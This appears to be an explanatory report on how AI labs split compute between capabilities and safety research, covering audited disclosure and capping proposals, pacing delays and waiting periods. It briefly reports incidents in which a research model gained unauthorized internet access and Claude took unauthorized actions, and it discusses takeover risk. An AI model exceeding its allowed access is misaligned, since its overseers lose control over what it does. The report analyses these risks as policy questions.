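When *K* is 2, AI's direct effect is a factor of 1.46 and the added compute contributes a factor of 1.37, so AI accounts for about 55% of the joint effect and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which puts AI's direct share of the whole acceleration at 44% and compute's at 36%. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

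He concedes that the price of chips is the weakest part of the argument. If each additional chip costs more than the last, a lab stops adding them sooner, and less of the joint effect should be credited to compute. By his calculation, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute before AI should be credited with 80% of the effect. A rise that steep may be plausible, because in 2026 Anthropic was paying high prices for chips at short notice, and each dollar of compute it took from customers instead would have cost it roughly $5 of revenue.

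The size of *K* is a bigger problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more productive the researchers must have become. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so for overall progress to double, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Because she gives labour and experiments equal weight, labour alone would have to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. She settles on about tenfold because researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

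If the staff are even roughly right about how much AI helps them, Tadepalli's rule would have required Anthropic to expand research compute tenfold beyond its normal growth within a year, which no supplier could have delivered. If compute did keep pace with productivity, a two- or threefold rise in both would have been enough to produce the acceleration METR found, which would mean the staff are greatly overestimating AI's help. Tadepalli argues from what a sensible lab would have done, and has no figures for Anthropic's research compute that would settle this.

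He doubts that Anthropic was slow to move its chips. For AI to deserve 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and he would be "shocked" if frontier labs neglected such an important decision. He also doesn't think labour matters enough more than compute to remove the problem, because labs spend less on research staff than on research compute.

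Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But Anthropic's safety policy separates AI's contribution from that of compute. By Cotra's summary, the company reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when progress doubles and a plausible reason is AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors it might reach that threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has, though her case is weaker if compute deserves more of the credit.

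A third explanation, which requires neither AI assistance nor extra chips, is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist points out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so each lab sped up once. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued, but its evidence for that is redacted.

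### Whether safety research is short of compute

More compute would help safety research only if a lack of compute is holding it back. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team said it held back their work in 2023 and 2024. But their experience doesn't show that a team with 6% of a much larger supply is short of compute today.

METR's own project had limits other than computing power. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data, and twice as many would hardly have improved the assessment. METR lacked access to unreleased models and permission to publish its best evidence, and it had only two and a half people's time for eleven weeks. Fewer redactions would have let other researchers check the assessment.

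How much computing power safety research needs probably depends on the kind of work. Testing whether a new training method makes a frontier model more honest may require training such a model several times, which takes a great many chips. Studying the inside of a finished model takes fewer chips but requires its weights, which the leading labs do not hand out. Designing a good test for deception mostly takes skilled people.

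Running the test can also be expensive, though less so relative to a lab's budget. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, a model attempts each one 100 times, and each attempt uses a million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the test costs $500,000. A nonprofit might have to give up the test at that price, but Anthropic probably spends that much on research compute in about ten minutes.

AI assistance will probably make compute more of a constraint on safety teams. When agents write the code, a safety researcher can prepare many more experiments in a week and will want chips to run them all. The Anthropic researcher described the same pressure to METR, though the quotation doesn't show whether that person worked on safety.

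Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how much safety research depends on its share of compute. The formula describes capabilities research, so applying it to safety is a guess. The table below keeps staff and total research compute constant and changes only safety's share. The exponent is 0.45 in the second column, on the assumption that compute matters as much for safety as for capabilities. It is 0.1 in the third, on the assumption that people, ideas and access matter much more than compute.

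| Safety's share of research compute | Speed of safety research, compute important | Speed of safety research, compute unimportant | Speed of capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12% | 1.37 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.72 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| 33% | 2.16 | 1.19 | 0.86 |

Doubling safety's share of compute would slow software progress by about 3%. It would speed up safety research by 37% if compute is important to that research and by 7% if it isn't. Because safety starts with so little compute, even a 7% gain looks like a reasonable trade for anyone who values the two kinds of research about equally. Managers of a lab in a close race may disagree, since a 3% delay in every new model might matter more to them than a slightly faster safety programme.

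The formula also assumes that the team has uses for the chips. If the team has already run every experiment it thinks worthwhile, more compute won't help until the team hires more people. Safety managers could say whether their teams are in that position, and whether they would rather have ten more researchers or twice the compute.

### A third of research budgets

Two years before Anthropic released its figure, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues proposed a far higher one. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1% to 3% of scientific papers on AI were about safety.

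Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of the share they asked for, but the two percentages measure different things. A research budget pays for staff as well as chips, and a lab could employ many safety researchers who use little compute. Ethical use is also broader than safety research and could include work on bias or some of the monitoring that Anthropic's figure may omit.

Spending on staff alone could hardly close the gap. If, as estimated, researchers' pay is about a third of a lab's research costs and compute is the rest, 6% of the compute is 4% of the research budget. Spending a quarter of the pay on safety researchers would add about 8 percentage points, for a total of 12%. To reach a third of the budget without giving safety more compute, the lab would have to spend 88% of its research pay on safety staff.

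So Anthropic almost certainly falls short of the proposed third under any narrow definition of safety. It might come closer under a broad definition, one that includes live monitoring and all the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. Whether a third is the right target is a separate question. Bengio and his colleagues argued that safety research should be a major part of AI research, and a fixed fraction makes that easy to state and check. But the fraction doesn't depend on how many good safety projects there are to fund, or on which ones need chips.

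A comparable figure from a competitor would show whether 6% is high or low for the industry. OpenAI does not seem to have published one. The 1% to 2% reported for Superalignment covered a single team, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's total for safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic have started to exchange other internal data. In November 2026 OpenAI published a curve of pretraining loss for its models from GPT-3.5 onward. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that labs rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". The curves show how fast each company's pretrained models have improved, but they can't be used to work out safety's share of research compute, because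 a lab could produce the same curve with a share of 1% or 30%.

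## Proposals to make AI safer by moving compute out of capabilities research

There is a case for a cautious lab to serve more customers and do less research. Most research makes models more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Safety work used only about 6% of research compute in the week Anthropic measured. While a chip is answering customers' questions, it can't be used to train a more dangerous model. People who object to product surges usually assume instead that compute does more for safety in research than in products.

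A surge in demand does less for safety if it slows safety research as much as capabilities research. Suppose a lab takes a fifth of the chips from every research team, and both kinds of research slow by the same percentage. The next model arrives later, but by then the lab's safety researchers have done no more work than they would have done before its release without the surge. The delay helps only people whose work doesn't depend on the lab's chips, such as legislators and outside researchers. For the delay to help its own safety research, the lab has to protect its safety teams from the cut or give them some of the chips it takes from other teams.

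### Larsen and Dean's plan

On 17 November 2026, Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published a plan for labs to release audited figures on how they use their compute, then move much of it out of capabilities research.

A lab would start by logging every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and who ran the job. For a research job, it would also record the code, the datasets and any other jobs or agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used for training.

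People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Capabilities work includes experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. Customers' exchanges with models also count if the lab trains on them. Spare chips, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use go into a separate idle category.

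Next, the lab converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies it. The report includes the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects that the lab did not class as capabilities work, chosen at random and weighted by compute. Larsen and Dean would first put these reports under the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires labs to publish, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries more legal risk. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if the lab were under strong pressure to mislead the auditor.

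Their illustrative case shows a lab before and after the move.

| Use of compute | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, with customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% | −46 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | +32 |
| Classifiers that guard against misuse | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

Customers get about 70% of the freed compute, which makes the plan cheaper for the lab because they pay for what they use. Safety and other non-capabilities research gets only 15%, but this nearly triples its share. The classifiers also get 15%, roughly what they need to handle the extra customer traffic, so each request gets about as much checking as before.

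Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

Labs have so far paused or delayed particular pieces of work, a much smaller step than capping capabilities research. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to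 the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

Just before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had slowed down too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the closed systems in which it tests agents. It drew staff for safety work from both products and capabilities research, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and giving pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features.

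Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Dario Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

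Neither company seems to have said where the freed compute went. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and compute for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham pause. If the compute did go to post-training, the delay moved none of it out of capabilities research.

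### How much time each measure buys

Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. The model's main assumption is that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

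The estimate is so low because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training methods during the delay and can use them once the run starts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up a software overhang and warns that it could produce a burst of progress when training resumes. Final training runs take only a minority of research compute, so a lab can postpone its largest run and continue most of its research.

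The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of waiting periods, in which a lab may not use a new model for AI research. In his essay, Amodei recommends that lawmakers require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Estimated median delay | Delay until |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
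| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of results are similar, but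 both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

Every row in the table comes from a group that wants compute caps, so the last row calls for some caution. The group's members have not claimed that caps are far better than waiting periods, though. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps "similarly good or slightly better". They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-lasting benefits.

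Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" compared with the gap between American labs, which are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim is consistent with the low estimate, because a delay can erase much of a lab's lead and still hardly change when someone builds a dangerous model.

### Whether customers should give up compute instead

Larsen and Dean would take chips from capabilities research and give most of them to customers. A lab could also get chips for safety by serving its customers less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare these two sources.

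The model starts with a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts. Total compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute it gets. If the lab multiplies the share for capabilities research by *f*, the journey takes

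12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√*f*) months

Halving the share of compute used for capabilities research makes *f* ½ and lengthens the time needed from 18 months to about 22. The delay is only four months because the lab's total compute keeps growing while its research proceeds more slowly. By this formula, a cut from 66% to 15%, as in Larsen and Dean's estimate, would cause a delay of about nine months, fairly close to the year they estimate.

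Gan takes the risk estimate from an AI Futures Project example in which the lab has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI over the period. That figure is a judgement, and Gan also tests 25%. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers, and they can lose up to 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, safety's share can rise from 5% to almost 15%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%. Giving safety more than a third of the compute at the beginning and less later lowers the chance to 51%, because early discoveries make every later model safer.

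Capabilities research becomes the cheaper source of compute for safety work once its share of compute exceeds about 64%. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should take compute from capabilities research before taking it from customers. But the remaining 73% or more also includes free users and internal use, so capabilities research may have had less than 64%.

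This result supports Larsen and Dean's choice to cut capabilities research, though it is not a reason to send most of the freed compute to customers. Diminishing returns to safety compute are a stronger argument for that. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. If extra service loses its value to customers more slowly than Gan assumes, taking compute from customers may sacrifice less than taking it from capabilities research.

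### More revenue and more misuse

A lab can earn enough from serving customers to buy more research compute than it gave up, as in the reinvestment model. Without a cap, moving chips to customers this year could speed up capabilities research next year. Capping capabilities research at a percentage of the lab's compute weakens this effect, because the cap applies to the new chips too. If a cap cut that share from 66% to 20%, the lab's total compute would have to grow 3.3-fold before capabilities research had as much as it did before the cap.

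Extra revenue alone is unlikely to achieve that. Gan cites estimates that cutting the price of tokens by 1% raises short-run use by little more than 1%. If use rises by 1.1% for each 1% price cut, a lab that cut prices enough to sell 2.7 times as much, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would increase its revenue by only about 9%. It would gain more if many customers were already waiting to buy at current prices, as Anthropic's were in early 2026.

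Ordinary growth in a lab's compute is a bigger problem for the cap. A fleet that grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's, grows 3.3-fold in about ten months. After that, capabilities research has more compute than it had before the cut, and the lab would have to keep lowering the cap to hold that compute level.

Wider use also causes harm. If the classifiers miss the same fraction of dangerous requests, the number of misses rises in proportion to traffic, so 2.7 times the traffic produces 2.7 times as many. Slower progress adds to the exposure because people use each model for longer before replacing it. Gan calls this state risk, which accumulates every month a model is in use. Training a more capable model carries a separate step risk, which is the same however long the lab takes.

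Slowing capabilities research can still reduce total risk, because safety researchers have longer to prepare for each advance. In Gan's main case, moving a unit of compute to safety from capabilities research removed 25% more risk than moving one from customers, even after counting the longer exposure. Customers' use can also help safety, since a lab learns about its models' failures by studying them in use. For reasons like this, Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. That share is a guess, and the case for slowing research is weaker if the true share is lower.

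### Rivals that don't slow down

A lab that cut capabilities research while its rivals did not would fall behind quickly. Under Greenblatt's formula, cutting it from 66% of compute to 20% slows software progress by about 42%, if the staff work at the same speed. After a year, the lab would be about five months behind a rival that started level with it and changed nothing, and few American labs have a lead that long.

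Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one lab can limit this risk by making its pause conditional. The lab would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if no other lab followed. Irving proposes a full pause, but the same approach would work for a partial cut. If the lab gave its rivals two months to respond to the cut from 66% to 20%, it would fall only about 25 days behind.

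Rivals are more likely to follow if they can check that the lab has slowed down. Larsen and Dean argue that audited disclosures would give them this assurance and could lead labs to compete on caution. Amodei has long hoped for a similar competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices once they lose job candidates for lacking them. But he admits that this works best for the leading lab, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

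China is harder to bring into such an arrangement. Amodei estimates that its models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American labs cut capabilities research to 20% of their compute and Chinese labs kept it at 66%, American labs would still have 2.7 times as much compute for that research. But competing American companies don't pool their chips, and Parrack considers the possibility that Chinese companies would.

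Slowing the research itself also leaves less for China to steal. Lifland points out that if a lab delays only its training runs, it accumulates unused algorithms that could leak. He still doubts that America can slow down enough by itself. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require an international agreement.

### Safety research that needs better models

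Some safety problems may appear only in models more capable than today's, so a lab that falls behind could be studying models that don't have those problems. Researchers also hope to use strong AI systems to do much of the safety work, and a lab that falls behind could have weaker systems to use. Amodei writes that capable AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" against dangerous ones.

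Safety researchers can still get new models under a cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a fifth of the compute still goes to capabilities research, so the lab keeps producing new models, and each remains the latest for longer. Waiting periods can also let safety teams use new models first. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule under which staff could use a new model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. This period would start when the lab gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights.

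The disagreement is partly about whether safety research now needs more time or better models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system in which labs advance when they have a strong case that doing so is safe, which would give people more time to use capable AI for safety research. Lifland has less faith in the labs' own "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. He doubts another year or two would be enough to work out how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

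### Where capabilities research ends

Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define capabilities research precisely. Their rule counts any job that makes models more able as capabilities research, which leaves less room for disguised capabilities work but also restricts some safety research. If a method for making a model more honest also makes it better at programming, experiments on it have to compete for the capped 20%. Gan finds that fixing the split in advance does little harm unless safety work also advances capabilities, so this overlap could make a rigid cap harmful.

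The dispute affects a cap on capabilities research less than a minimum for safety. Suppose the lab and its auditor disagree about work that takes 5% of all compute. Reclassifying that work as capabilities research would raise the category's share in the example from 20% to 25%, still far below the original 66%. But the share for other research would fall from 11% to 6%, nearly back to where it started. Irving notes that a lab that pauses alone can avoid some of this trouble by defining the pause by its existing teams and projects.

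Jakub Pachocki has proposed a limit that would not require classifying jobs. Labs would agree not to train models past a certain pretraining loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that this one has drawbacks as a limit. A lab could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without exceeding the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI development.

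In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means." He expects governments to attempt it anyway as AI gets more capable, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.
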